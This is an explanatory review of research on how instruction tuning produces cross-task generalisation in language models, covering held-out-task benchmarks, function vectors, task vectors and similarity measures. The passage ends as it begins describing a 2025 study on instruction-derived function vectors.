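# Does fine-tuning for task generalisation rest on internal task structure in language models?

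## What it means for fine-tuning to generalise across tasks

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. Developers usually then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the tasks they want it to do. A model fine-tuned on some tasks often gets better at tasks the examples didn't cover. Researchers call this cross-task generalisation, and they have not settled what changes inside the model to produce it.

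In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google (2021) fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on translation, summarisation, sentiment analysis and several other kinds of task. They kept natural language inference, the task of judging whether one statement follows from another, out of the fine-tuning data and then tested the model on it. In one test item, the model reads that a German singer came fifth in a talent show despite bad reviews from the jury every week, and must judge whether it follows that people on television disliked him. Over five inference datasets, the model averaged 47.0% correct before fine-tuning and 56.2% after it, compared with about 37% for blind guessing.

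### Terms

A *base model* is a language model that has only been pretrained on text. *Post-training* is all training after pretraining. It often begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce correct outputs for given inputs. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The open OLMo-2 models went through SFT, DPO and RL in that order, and *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) compares the versions from each stage.

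*Instruction tuning* is supervised fine-tuning on many tasks, each stated as an instruction with its answer. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) defines its loss, the quantity that training drives down, as the negative log-likelihood of the answers. For an instruction $I$ and an answer made of tokens (words or parts of words) $c_1, \dots, c_n$, that is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(c_t \mid I, c_1, \dots, c_{t-1})$$

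The loss formula has no term for tasks. Any change that makes the right answer more probable lowers the loss. A lower loss may mean that the model has become better at inference, or only that it has learned to reply with "yes", "no" or "it's impossible to say".

A *task* here is a mapping from inputs to correct outputs, such as from a word to its antonym, no matter how someone asks for it. *Format* is how the task is presented and how the model has to answer, including wording, language, layout, answer length, and whether the question is multiple choice or open. "What is the opposite of hot?" and a four-option quiz item on the same word are the same task in different formats. A *held-out task* is one that researchers keep out of the fine-tuning data to measure generalisation on it.

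### The held-out-task test

Wei and colleagues counted a task as unseen only if no dataset for the same type of task appeared in training. Some earlier work had required only that the task's own dataset be missing, even if similar datasets were present. They sorted 62 datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. For each cluster they tested, they tuned a separate model with that whole cluster left out. For the inference test they also left out paraphrase detection, since two paraphrases entail each other. They called the tuned model FLAN.

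Training on a wider variety of tasks improved performance on held-out ones. In a separate experiment, the team held out inference, commonsense reasoning and closed-book question answering (questions about the world with no passage to consult), and tuned on one other cluster of tasks, then two, up to seven. The average held-out score rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis, and showed no sign of levelling off. Using more datasets per cluster also helped, by almost 10% on average, but more wordings of the instructions for each dataset made very little difference. The instructions themselves mattered. A version tuned with only the dataset's name in front of each input averaged at best 47.0 over four held-out clusters, against 55.2 for FLAN.

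Tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at held-out tasks. FLAN also beat its base model on only three of seven tests of commonsense reasoning and coreference (working out what a word such as "it" refers to). Wei and colleagues point out that many of these tests involve finishing a sentence or passage, which the model already learned to do in pretraining, so an instruction adds little.

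Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* with T0, a much smaller model of 11 billion parameters. They held out four kinds of task, including inference, and T0 beat its untuned counterpart on every dataset. This comparison is cleaner than FLAN's in one respect, because both models got the same prompts.

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) then ran a larger test in *Super-NaturalInstructions*. Their collection holds 1,616 tasks of 76 types, each with a definition and worked examples in a uniform schema. For the English test, they trained a model, Tk-Instruct, on 757 tasks and tested it on 119 others. They scored its free-form answers with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

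| Method | Score on 119 held-out English tasks |
|---|---|
| Copying the answer of a random example in the prompt | 28.5 |
| T5, untuned (11 billion parameters) | 30.2 |
| T0 (11 billion) | 32.3 |
| GPT-3, untuned (175 billion) | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT (175 billion) | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct (11 billion) | 62.0 |
| T5 trained directly on the test tasks | 74.3 |

Fine-tuning roughly doubled the score of T5, the model Tk-Instruct is built on. In further runs with a smaller version, the score on held-out tasks rose by a steady amount each time the number of training tasks was multiplied by a given factor, but using more than 64 examples per task brought no gain. Both results agree with FLAN's finding that the variety of tasks matters more than the number of examples of each.

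T0's result in the table is odd, because it starts from the same base model as Tk-Instruct and had generalised well in its own tests, yet here it barely improves on no tuning. Wang and colleagues suspected that their instructions differed too much in style from the prompts T0 had trained on. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, later found a good part of the explanation. On classification tasks, only 64.6% of T0's answers were among the permitted labels. When they forced the model to choose a permitted label, its accuracy rose from 34.0% to 51.3%, above a small Tk-Instruct under the same constraint. Some of T0's answers had therefore been marked wrong for their form on tasks it could do. This could not happen in T0's own tests, because Sanh and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the valid options. The constraint did not help on tasks with free-text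 answers, where T0 stayed at 27.4 against 42.2 for the small Tk-Instruct.

Wang and colleagues also found that prompt format affected scores within their own collection, even when the tasks stayed the same. A model tuned on task definitions alone scored 45.0 when the test prompt gave a definition. A model tuned on pairs of examples scored 22.4 on that prompt, but 49.3 when the prompt gave two examples.

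### Later tests

According to *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026), nearly all leading models now go through some form of instruction tuning. The held-out-task test has spread to other kinds of post-training. A common way to score it, used in *TMS* (2026), is to subtract the base model's score from the tuned model's and average the difference over every task left out of the training.

An average of this kind can hide losses. *Vero* (2026) used RL to train vision-language models on one category of task at a time, then tested them on all six categories. Training on spatial tasks raised scores on science and mathematics questions by 3.5 points in one model and 6.6 in another. But in one of the two models, training on any category other than captioning lowered the score for captioning and instruction following by 15.8 to 35.5 points. Training on a mix of the categories removed the losses, much as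 extra clusters had helped FLAN.

Researchers have also asked whether SFT generalises worse than RL. *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a January 2026 study of agents, cites a comparison on single-turn tasks in which RL preserved more generalisation. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) traces some of SFT's failures to training in which the instruction never changes. When the training data included varied prompts, the tuned models handled new wordings of the instruction far better. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that during SFT on long worked solutions, performance in other domains first falls, then recovers and improves, so a short training run can look like a failure to generalise.

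The content of the training examples also seems to matter. In *PhysFieldBench* (2026), SFT on final answers alone raised a vision-language model's chance-adjusted score from −8.1 to 58.2 on the trained tasks, but the tuned model scored only 16.2 on held-out tasks. A version trained on written-out reasoning scored 22.3 on the held-out tasks, and further training with RL raised that to 33.3.

### Why a held-out score does not show what the model learned

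A higher score on a held-out task means that something useful carried over from training. It is hard to tell what, because held-out tasks usually share some features with the training tasks.

The items in FLAN's inference test ask "can we conclude that" some statement holds, and then print a list of options. So do items from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage. BoolQ belongs to the reading-comprehension cluster, which stayed in the training data when inference was held out. The tuned model had therefore probably been trained on the phrase, the layout and choosing from a printed list before it was tested on inference. The base model had no such training, and Wei and colleagues could not give it the same prompts, because when told to translate "The dog runs" into French, it continued with "The dog runs after the cat". They tested it with prompts that resemble ordinary text, so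 the gain of nine points reflects a change of prompt as well as model.

BoolQ also makes it doubtful that inference was a new task, since much of BoolQ involves judging what follows from a passage. Sanh and colleagues call the division of language tasks into categories "fuzzy", and say that they grouped their datasets by format more than by the skill required. Holding out a category defined this way does not guarantee that the model had no training in the skill.

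A model can also score higher on held-out tasks by learning which answers are permitted and guessing among them. Kung and Peng tuned a small T5 model on the Super-NaturalInstructions tasks with one example per task, and its accuracy on held-out classification tasks rose from 12.8% to 43%. Picking at random among the permitted labels scores 42.6%. The same tuning raised the share of the model's answers in a permitted form from 27% to 97%, so learning which labels to choose from could account for nearly the whole gain. Kung and Peng also report that removing most of the meaning from the training instructions lowered performance only slightly.

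In some cases the base model could already do the task before tuning. On French-to-English translation, FLAN's base model scored 7.2 on BLEU (another measure of overlap with a reference) without examples and 34.7 with five examples in the prompt, while FLAN scored 35.5 without any. The pattern was the same on a sentiment test, where the base model scored 51.0% without examples and 92.3% with five, and FLAN scored 92.6%. In these cases, tuning removed the need for examples. On the hardest inference sets, examples did not bring the base model up to FLAN's level. In the first round of ANLI, whose questions people wrote to defeat language models, the base model scored 39.0% with five examples and FLAN scored 47.7%. Examples in a prompt convey the format along with the task, so these comparisons don't show which of the two the base model was missing.

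The same problem arises with agents, models that carry out long jobs with software tools. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a model at the company Surge AI on 363 tasks from professional work, with SFT and then RL. Its success rate on 40 held-out tasks from the same collection rose from 10.0% to 27.5%. They treat this result only as a check on the pipeline, because those tasks share tool descriptions, graders and templates with the training set. On five outside benchmarks the gains were smaller, from 2.8 to 9.6 points, and the largest was on the benchmark from which the training collection had borrowed some of its tools. The model also improved on the two benchmarks that test software engineering, which was not among the training tasks. This was a single training run, so the smaller gains deserve caution. Even a real gain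 on software could come from a general habit, such as testing its work. On one of the two software benchmarks, the share of attempts in which the model ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%.

A better design varies task and format separately. *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning* (2026) combines each of twelve tasks with six answer formats and leaves two of the formats out of training, to test whether scores drop when the format is new but the task is the same.

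### Three hypotheses

The proposed explanations differ over what happens to *task representations*. A task representation is an internal state that encodes which task to do, separately from the answer, and that changes the model's behaviour when researchers move or remove it. Function vectors, which researchers compute from a few of the model's attention heads, are one candidate.

Under the **strengthening hypothesis**, fine-tuning generalises because it builds task representations or strengthens weak ones. Training on many tasks would help the model form a clear state for a new one. If so, the base model should do a held-out task better when given the tuned model's state for that task than when using its own. The other two views give no reason to expect this improvement.

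On the **read-out hypothesis**, the base model already represents the tasks, and fine-tuning changes how later computation (the *read-out*) turns those representations into answers. *Patches of Nonlinearity* cites earlier work for the more general idea that fine-tuning reuses a pretrained model's capabilities and adds no new ones. The read-out hypothesis predicts that the base model's state for a held-out task, placed in the tuned model, will work as well as the tuned model's state, even in answer formats not used in training. The strengthening hypothesis predicts that the base model's state will do worse, and the format hypothesis predicts that the benefit will be limited to formats used in training.

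The **format hypothesis** is that fine-tuning teaches answer format and general habits that suit many tasks, such as choosing from the listed options or checking one's work. Kung and Peng suggest a version of it, in which models may gain mostly from learning the output format and guessing. The hypothesis predicts that most of the gain on a held-out task disappears when the task's format is very different from any in training, whereas the other two hypotheses predict that much of it remains.

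These explanations can all hold for one model, each accounting for part of the gain. In Kung and Peng's experiment, one example per task raised the model to the level of guessing, which format can explain. With 200 examples per task it reached 52%, nine points higher, and knowing the permitted labels does not by itself account for that difference. How much each explanation contributes may also vary by task. FLAN's base model needed only a few examples to translate from French, so new task representations probably explain little of FLAN's gain there. They could explain more of its improvement on ANLI.

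## How researchers find and test a task representation

To tell whether fine-tuning strengthens task representations, researchers need to find them and check that the model uses them. They developed most of their methods on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt, such as "hot: cold, big: small, dark:", without changing its weights. They can apply the same methods to fine-tuned models, so anything the methods miss limits how well they can test the three hypotheses.

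### The residual stream and attention heads

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token of the text. Its layers run in sequence, and each adds something to every vector. The running total is the *residual stream*, and its value at one layer and one token is a *hidden state*. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

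Part of what a layer adds comes from its *attention heads*. A head gives each token so far a weight, takes some information from each in proportion to its weight, and adds the result to the current token's vector. The rest comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector on its own. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the hidden state of the last token after layer $\ell$ as

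$$\mathbf{h}_\ell = \mathbf{h}_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $m_\ell$ is the output of the MLP and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of head $j$. GPT-J, a model of 6 billion parameters that they study in most detail, has 28 layers with 16 heads each, or 448 heads.

Each head's output is a separate term in the sum, so researchers can change one and leave the others alone. In *activation patching*, they replace an internal state in one run of the model with the state from another run. If the answer changes, the replaced state affected it. Todd and colleagues look for the task representation in the attention heads because only the heads move information between tokens, and the last token has to get its information about the task from the examples.

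### The function-vector procedure

They began with a crude test. They averaged GPT-J's hidden state at layer 12 over many antonym prompts, always at the last token, and added the average to the same layer while the model processed a new word without any examples. The model then produced the antonym 24.3% of the time. The average state evidently carried something about the task, and the full procedure narrows it down to a few heads:

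1. Collect prompts with ten examples of a task, and keep those that the model completes correctly. For each head, average its output at the last token over 100 of these prompts.
2. Make a second set of prompts in which the answers are shuffled among the examples. The layout and the words stay the same, but the examples no longer show the task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, and replace the output of one head with its average from step 1.
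4. Record how much this raises the probability of the right answer. Repeat for every head, on 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks, and average the results.
5. Take the heads with the highest scores, and add up their average outputs for the task in question. The sum is the task's function vector. Todd and colleagues used 10 heads for GPT-J and 100 for the largest Llama 2 model.
6. Add the function vector to the hidden state of the last token in a new prompt, about a third of the way up the layers, and see whether the model does the task.

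The quantity in step 4 is the *causal indirect effect* (CIE) of a head. For a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$ with right answer $y$,

$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $f(\tilde p)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$, and $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ is the head's average output on correct prompts for task $t$. The average of the CIE over prompts and tasks is the head's average indirect effect. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of heads that score highest, the function vector is

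$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

Suppose a model given the shuffled prompt "hot: small, big: down, up: cold, dark:" assigns "light" a probability of 0.10 (all numbers here are invented). Restoring head A raises the probability to 0.28, so head A has a CIE of 0.18. Restoring head B raises the probability only to 0.11, a CIE of 0.01, and restoring head C lowers it to 0.07, a CIE of −0.03. If head A has a CIE of 0.10 on a second antonym prompt, its mean for antonyms is 0.14. If its mean for country capitals is 0.06, its average over the two tasks is 0.10.

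Suppose that A and another head, D, rank highest. Simplified to two numbers each, their average outputs on antonym prompts are (0.4, −0.1) and (0.2, 0.3). The antonym function vector is their sum, (0.6, 0.2). The vector for capitals is the sum of the same heads' average outputs on capital prompts, so it points in a different direction.

Todd and colleagues tested the vectors on six simple tasks, including antonyms, plurals and English-to-French translation of single words. They counted only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples, so the scores below measure how much of that ability the vector restores.

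| Model | Shuffled examples | With function vector | No examples | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

Shuffled prompts separate task from format better than prompts with no examples. They already show the layout and the kind of word that can be an answer, and this alone raises GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 39.1%, though a model can sometimes guess the task even from wrong pairs. Adding the vector raises accuracy to 90.8%, and this further gain must come from something the shuffled examples didn't supply. When the prompt has no examples, the vector may be supplying both format and task.

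The vectors also worked in prompts unlike the ones they came from. After the words "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave the antonym 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it. Across 20 other question-and-answer layouts without examples, the vectors raised average accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%, though results differed greatly between layouts. Researchers have since extracted function vectors from written instructions as well as from examples.

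### Does the vector carry the task or the answer?

Todd and colleagues argue that a function vector does more than make certain words more likely. If the antonym vector were a fixed offset $v$ between word vectors, adding it to "big" would give "small", and adding it to "small" would give "big". But $w + v = w'$ and $w' + v = w$ together imply $2v = 0$, so no such offset exists.

The researchers also tried to rebuild function vectors from vocabulary alone. When they converted a vector directly into word probabilities, the top words were often possible answers to the task, such as plural nouns for the plural task and capital cities for the capital task. They then built new vectors that favoured the same top 100 words. For antonyms, the new vector scored 4.8%, against 48.2% for the original. For capitals, it scored 58.1% against 83.2%, so a good part of the original capital vector's effect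 may come from favouring the names of capitals.

A third piece of evidence is that function vectors have their largest effect in the early and middle layers and almost none in the last ones. An offset that acted directly on the output words would work in the last layers too. The later layers must therefore do further computation, the read-out, to turn the vector into an answer. This makes comparisons between a base model and a tuned one harder to interpret. If a function vector has more effect in the tuned model, the vector may be better or the read-out may be.

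Some function vectors can be added and subtracted to make a vector for another task. Todd and colleagues took the vector for "give the capital of the first country in the list", subtracted the one for "copy the first item" and added the one for "copy the last item". With the resulting vector, GPT-J named the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it had ten examples of that task. The same arithmetic worked only 6% of the time for translating the last word into French.

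In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) distinguish two kinds of attention head, working mainly with classification, where the model has to choose a label such as "positive" or "negative". The outputs of *task-recognition heads* point towards the permitted labels as a group, while *task-learning heads* favour the right label over the others. Yang and colleagues argue that the recognition heads explain why task vectors work in prompts without examples, since the model's main trouble there is that its hidden state doesn't point towards the labels at all. If so, a vector can restore a lot of accuracy just by conveying which answers are allowed, which is close to what fine-tuning teaches under the format hypothesis.

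### Two things called a task vector

In the same month as Todd and colleagues, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) described a simpler representation in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. Their prompts have the form "apple → red, lime → green, corn →", and their task vector is the whole hidden state at the last arrow, at a middle layer. They extract it from a single prompt, without selecting heads, and use it to replace the hidden state at the arrow of a new prompt. A function vector is instead a sum of averages that researchers add to the existing hidden state.

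The last arrow comes after the query, so its hidden state could contain the answer to "corn" as well as the task. Hendel and colleagues therefore extract the vector with a dummy query, such as "plum", and patch it into a run whose prompt is only "corn →". The examples can then affect the run only through the vector, which was computed without "corn". Over 18 tasks with one-token answers, the models kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy they reached with examples in the prompt. Without the examples or the vector, they kept 10 to 20% of that accuracy.

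They also tested the vector on prompts whose examples showed a different task. In one test, the examples showed how to give the next letter of the alphabet, but the patched vector came from a task that converts letters to upper case. The model gave the upper-case letter 77% of the time. When the examples showed the past tense and the vector came from a task that gives the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. This is stronger evidence than success on an empty prompt, because the vector overrode a competing task that the model could otherwise do.

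*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes a criterion for when a model has formed a task vector. Patching in the vector must raise the model's accuracy above what it achieves without examples and close to what it achieves with them.

The name "task vector" came from Ilharco and colleagues (2023), who used it for something else. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, describe it as the difference between a model's weights after fine-tuning and before:

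$$\tau = \theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

Such a vector exists whenever fine-tuning has changed the weights, and it contains every change, whether to a representation, its read-out or a habit of answering briefly. Its existence therefore favours none of the three hypotheses. Hendel and colleagues' vector is a hidden state that arises while the model processes a prompt, and a base model can have one. From here on, "task vector" means this hidden state.

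### Probes and similarity measures

Patching takes a separate run for every hidden state tested, so it is often easier to record many states and look for structure in them.

A *linear probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to name the task from a hidden state $\mathbf{h}$. It gives task $k$ the probability

$$p(k \mid \mathbf{h}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b})_k$$

and training adjusts only $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$, not the language model. If the probe does well on hidden states it wasn't trained on, the states contain information about the task in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

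*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) measures how similar two sets of hidden states are, for example those of a base model and a tuned one on the same $n$ prompts. Put the states in two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per prompt, and subtract the mean from each column. The linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

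where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It does not change if someone rotates all the states of one model together or multiplies them by a constant, so it compares how the states lie relative to each other.

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) compares distances. For each model, researchers compute how different the states for every pair of prompts are, often as one minus their correlation, and then correlate the two lists of differences:

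$$D^X_{ij} = 1 - \mathrm{corr}(\mathbf{x}_i, \mathbf{x}_j), \qquad \mathrm{RSA}(X, Y) = \rho\big(D^X_{i<j},\, D^Y_{i<j}\big)$$

Here $\rho$ is usually a rank correlation. For example, again with invented numbers, two antonym prompts in the base model might differ from each other by 0.1 and from a translation prompt by 0.8 and 0.9. In the tuned model, the same three differences might be 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. Their order is the same, so RSA is 1, even though the tuned model separates the two tasks much less clearly.

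These measures don't show that the model uses the information they detect. A probe can succeed on information that no later layer uses. It can also succeed by detecting wording rather than the task, since prompts for different tasks tend to contain different words.

CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the states vary most, which may not be the ones that affect the answer. If a base model's states vary along one direction, and fine-tuning adds a second, unrelated direction with a tenth of the variance, CKA is 0.995, even if every answer now depends on the new direction. If the new direction instead has three times the variance of the old one, CKA falls to 0.32, even if nothing later in the model depends on it. A high CKA also doesn't guarantee that patching between the models will work. If the tuned model's states were a rotated copy of the base model's, CKA would be 1, but a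 base state patched into the tuned model would point in the wrong direction. RSA has the same basic weakness, because it compares the distances between states without measuring how the model uses them.

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, found this gap between presence and use. They gave Gemma 3 models prompts made of "Q:" and "A:" lines and trained probes to tell 14 simple tasks apart. Once the prompt contained at least one full example, the probes identified the task almost perfectly from every format token tested, including the letter "Q" and the line break. Accuracy stayed high on tasks that shared a vocabulary. They then patched the states from the same tokens into prompts without examples. Only the state from the colon just before the answer reliably restored the task, and for most tasks the other tokens' states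 restored almost nothing.

Patching and removal come closer to showing that a model uses a representation. Patching shows that a state is enough to bring about the task in a new prompt, while removal shows whether the model needs that state. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* that in-context learning collapses when researchers erase the outputs of function-vector heads. But other parts of the model may compensate for a removed head, so a small drop in performance is weak evidence that the head did nothing.

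### What a single vector misses

The tasks in these studies are mostly one-word mappings. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue that even some simple tasks involve mappings that a single vector can't represent. They propose that a task vector acts like a single example that blends all the examples in the prompt.

They derive the consequences in a simplified transformer with linear attention. Such a model predicts an output by multiplying the input by a matrix that it builds from the examples. With a single blended example $(\mathbf{x}_v, \mathbf{y}_v)$, the matrix is $\mathbf{y}_v \mathbf{x}_v^\top$, and the prediction for a new input $\mathbf{x}$ is

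$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{y}_v \, (\mathbf{x}_v^\top \mathbf{x})$$

The term in brackets is a single number, so every prediction lies along the direction $\mathbf{y}_v$, which makes the matrix *rank-one*. A rank-one matrix can't handle most tasks that run both ways, such as turning "a" into "A" and "B" into "b". To send $\mathbf{x}$ to $\mathbf{y}$ and $\mathbf{y}$ back to $\mathbf{x}$, it would need both to lie along the same direction, so that $\mathbf{y} = c\,\mathbf{x}$. Going there and back multiplies $\mathbf{x}$ by $c^2$, which must equal 1, so either $\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{x}$ or $\mathbf{y} = -\mathbf{x}$.

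Dong and colleagues tested the prediction on Llama-7B with ten examples:

| Task | One way, task vector | Both ways, examples in prompt | Both ways, task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 91% | 100% | 55% |
| Present tense and "-ing" form | 95% | 80% | 41% |
| Singular and plural | 78% | 76% | 51% |
| English and French | 84% | 54% | 35% |

The case task gives the clearest result because the model does it perfectly from examples. With the vector, it produced the right letter but got the case right only about half the time. It struggled with French even when given examples, so the vector is not the only problem there. Copying and antonyms were the exceptions, which fits the theory if the model represents antonyms as near opposites. Antonyms, which Todd and colleagues used to show that a function vector is more than an offset, may therefore be an unusually easy two-way task.

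Wang and colleagues' study of few-shot examples gives some independent support to the idea of a blend. They restricted attention so that the last token could draw on only one example at a time, and extracted a function vector for each. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the vector from the full prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, and had most of that vector's effect when added to a new prompt. This supports the claim that examples add up, but not the rank-one limit, which Dong and colleagues proved only for the simplified model.

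Xiong and colleagues locate another weakness in the arithmetic of attention. When a prompt contains examples, the output of a head is exactly

$$\mathbf{u} = w\,\mathbf{u}' + \mathbf{b}$$

where $\mathbf{u}'$ is what the head would produce if it ignored the examples, $w$ is the share of its attention that stays on other tokens, and $\mathbf{b}$ is what it takes from the examples. A fixed vector can add something like $\mathbf{b}$, but it can't scale down $\mathbf{u}'$, which depends on the input. Their method stores both $w$ and $\mathbf{b}$ for every head. Over eight tasks and four models, they report that it did best overall, while fixed vectors recovered much of the benefit of examples on simple tasks and failed on ones that need several steps of reasoning. Instruction tuning often aims at tasks of the harder sort, so a comparison that relies on single vectors could miss much of what it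 changes.

Li and colleagues found that, on two counting tasks, vectors from prompts with 32 examples restored less than half of the accuracy that the models had when given the examples directly. When a prompt asked for a different operation on each of several words, the vector produced only the first operation, and states that carried the later ones formed at the commas between answers. If fine-tuning moves a task representation to another token, researchers who check only one fixed token could therefore wrongly conclude that fine-tuning weakened the representation.

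Summing over heads can also hide the fact that some work against others. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three small Pythia models pairs of numbers with labels that followed a hidden rule, such as "A if the sum is above 7, otherwise B". He selected heads whose outputs depended on the example labels and tested each one's effect on the answer. Some heads, which he calls *writers*, supported the right label, while others, which he calls *cancellers*, worked against it. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule type. In one combination, removing the writers lowered the log-odds of the right label by 0.25, removing the cancellers raised them by 0.29, and removing both left them unchanged.

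The models were barely better than chance at these tasks, scoring 55 to 61% on a choice of two labels, so the gains may not carry over to tasks that a model does well. Wang also chose the heads by a different method from Todd and colleagues, and does not establish how much the two selections overlap. Cancellers are not always a hindrance, since removing one group of them made the same model worse at antonyms. But if fine-tuning weakened cancellers, the right answer would become more likely without any head carrying a stronger signal for the task. Measuring the total effect would not distinguish this from a stronger task representation.

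## The case that fine-tuning builds or strengthens task representations

A model fine-tuned on many tasks uses the same weights for all of them, even though the same input can need a different answer in each. Given "hot", it has to produce "cold" for antonyms, "chaud" for French and "HOT" for capital letters. To lower its loss on all three, it must work out from the instruction which mapping to apply and pass that information to the layers that produce the answer. It could learn a separate computation for every instruction, but an internal code for the task would let different wordings of the same task share the later computation, so training should favour such a code.

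On this view, fine-tuning helps with a new task because the model can represent that task in the same code it uses for others. If similar tasks have similar states, an instruction for an unfamiliar task should produce a state that is near those of similar tasks or combines parts of them, and the later layers can already act on it. This would explain why Tk-Instruct improved with more training tasks but not with more than 64 examples of each. Todd and colleagues used vector arithmetic to build a working vector for one task from the vectors for three others, which suggests that at least some task states combine in this way.

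Fine-tuning may not use a shared representation even where one exists. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), models pretrained on several tasks formed shared representations of the entities in those tasks. Fine-tuning then introduced new entities, but training on some tasks harmed the spread of knowledge about them to other tasks. The paper suggests that training on such tasks can change parts of the hidden space that the other tasks don't use.

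### Early evidence from clusters and layers

Two 2024 studies compared hidden states to look for a task code. In *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering*, Wu and Varshney (2024) trained a six-layer transformer from scratch on a miniature version of instruction tuning. Each task was a short list of random pairings between symbols, and its instructions were strings that followed a few invented grammar rules. Many tasks shared the same inputs, so the input alone did not identify the task.

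Wu and Varshney clustered the hidden states at the last token before the answer, using a standard algorithm at intervals during training, and compared the clusters with the true tasks. The match improved throughout training, and on the training data it ended above 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They also changed a single word in some instructions and assigned the new version to a different task. Most of these near-copies still fell into different clusters from the originals, so similar wording can't explain the result.

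The clusters extended to instructions the model had not trained on. When Wu and Varshney predicted the answer to a new item from the training items with the nearest hidden states, accuracy rose during training and then levelled off at a high value. But the model had trained on every task, and only the instructions were new. In full-sized models, they also found that the clusters were about as clear without instruction tuning as with it.

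Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024), in *Layer by Layer*, tuned one copy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on more than 60 datasets from the FLAN collection, and a separate copy on each dataset alone. At every layer, they used CKA to measure how closely the multi-task model's hidden states at the last prompt token resembled those of the single-task copies. If its states on translation prompts resembled those of the translation-only copy, for example, they took this as a sign that it had acquired the same task-specific information.

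In the base model, similarity to the single-task copies fell with depth and varied widely between tasks. It was high for sentiment, paraphrase and closed-book questions, and low for translation, summarisation and reading comprehension. In the multi-task model, similarity was high for all the training tasks in layers 10 to 15, and remained fairly high up to the last layer, 32. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model switches from general to task-specific processing in layers 10 to 15. In plots of the hidden states from those layers, tasks also formed more distinct groups in the multi-task model than in the base model.

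In layers 1 to 9, the multi-task model often resembled the single-task copies less than the base model did. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that training on many tasks makes the lower layers more general, although a lower CKA only shows that the states differ. A base model may also still be able to do a task that has a low score. Translation scored low in Llama 2, but FLAN's base model translated from French almost as well as FLAN when given five examples.

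Zhao and colleagues also tested seven tasks that they had left out of the tuning, including maths problems and word-sense disambiguation. They compared both the multi-task model and the base model with copies tuned on each of these tasks. In the middle and upper layers, the multi-task model came to be as similar to those copies as the base model was, and then more similar, so part of the change carried over. But the scores varied so much between tasks that they could not identify any layers where the model became task-specific, and they conclude that their map of the layers does not generalise to unseen tasks. They suggest that the more general lower layers may be what helps with new tasks. These results give the strengthening hypothesis only limited support, because the hypothesis predicts a clear state for the new task itself.

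### Function vectors from instructions

Neither of these studies patched or removed an internal state, so neither shows that the models use the structure it found. Guy Davidson and colleagues ran a causal test in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (NeurIPS 2025). They adapted the function-vector procedure from examples to written instructions and compared base models with their post-trained versions.

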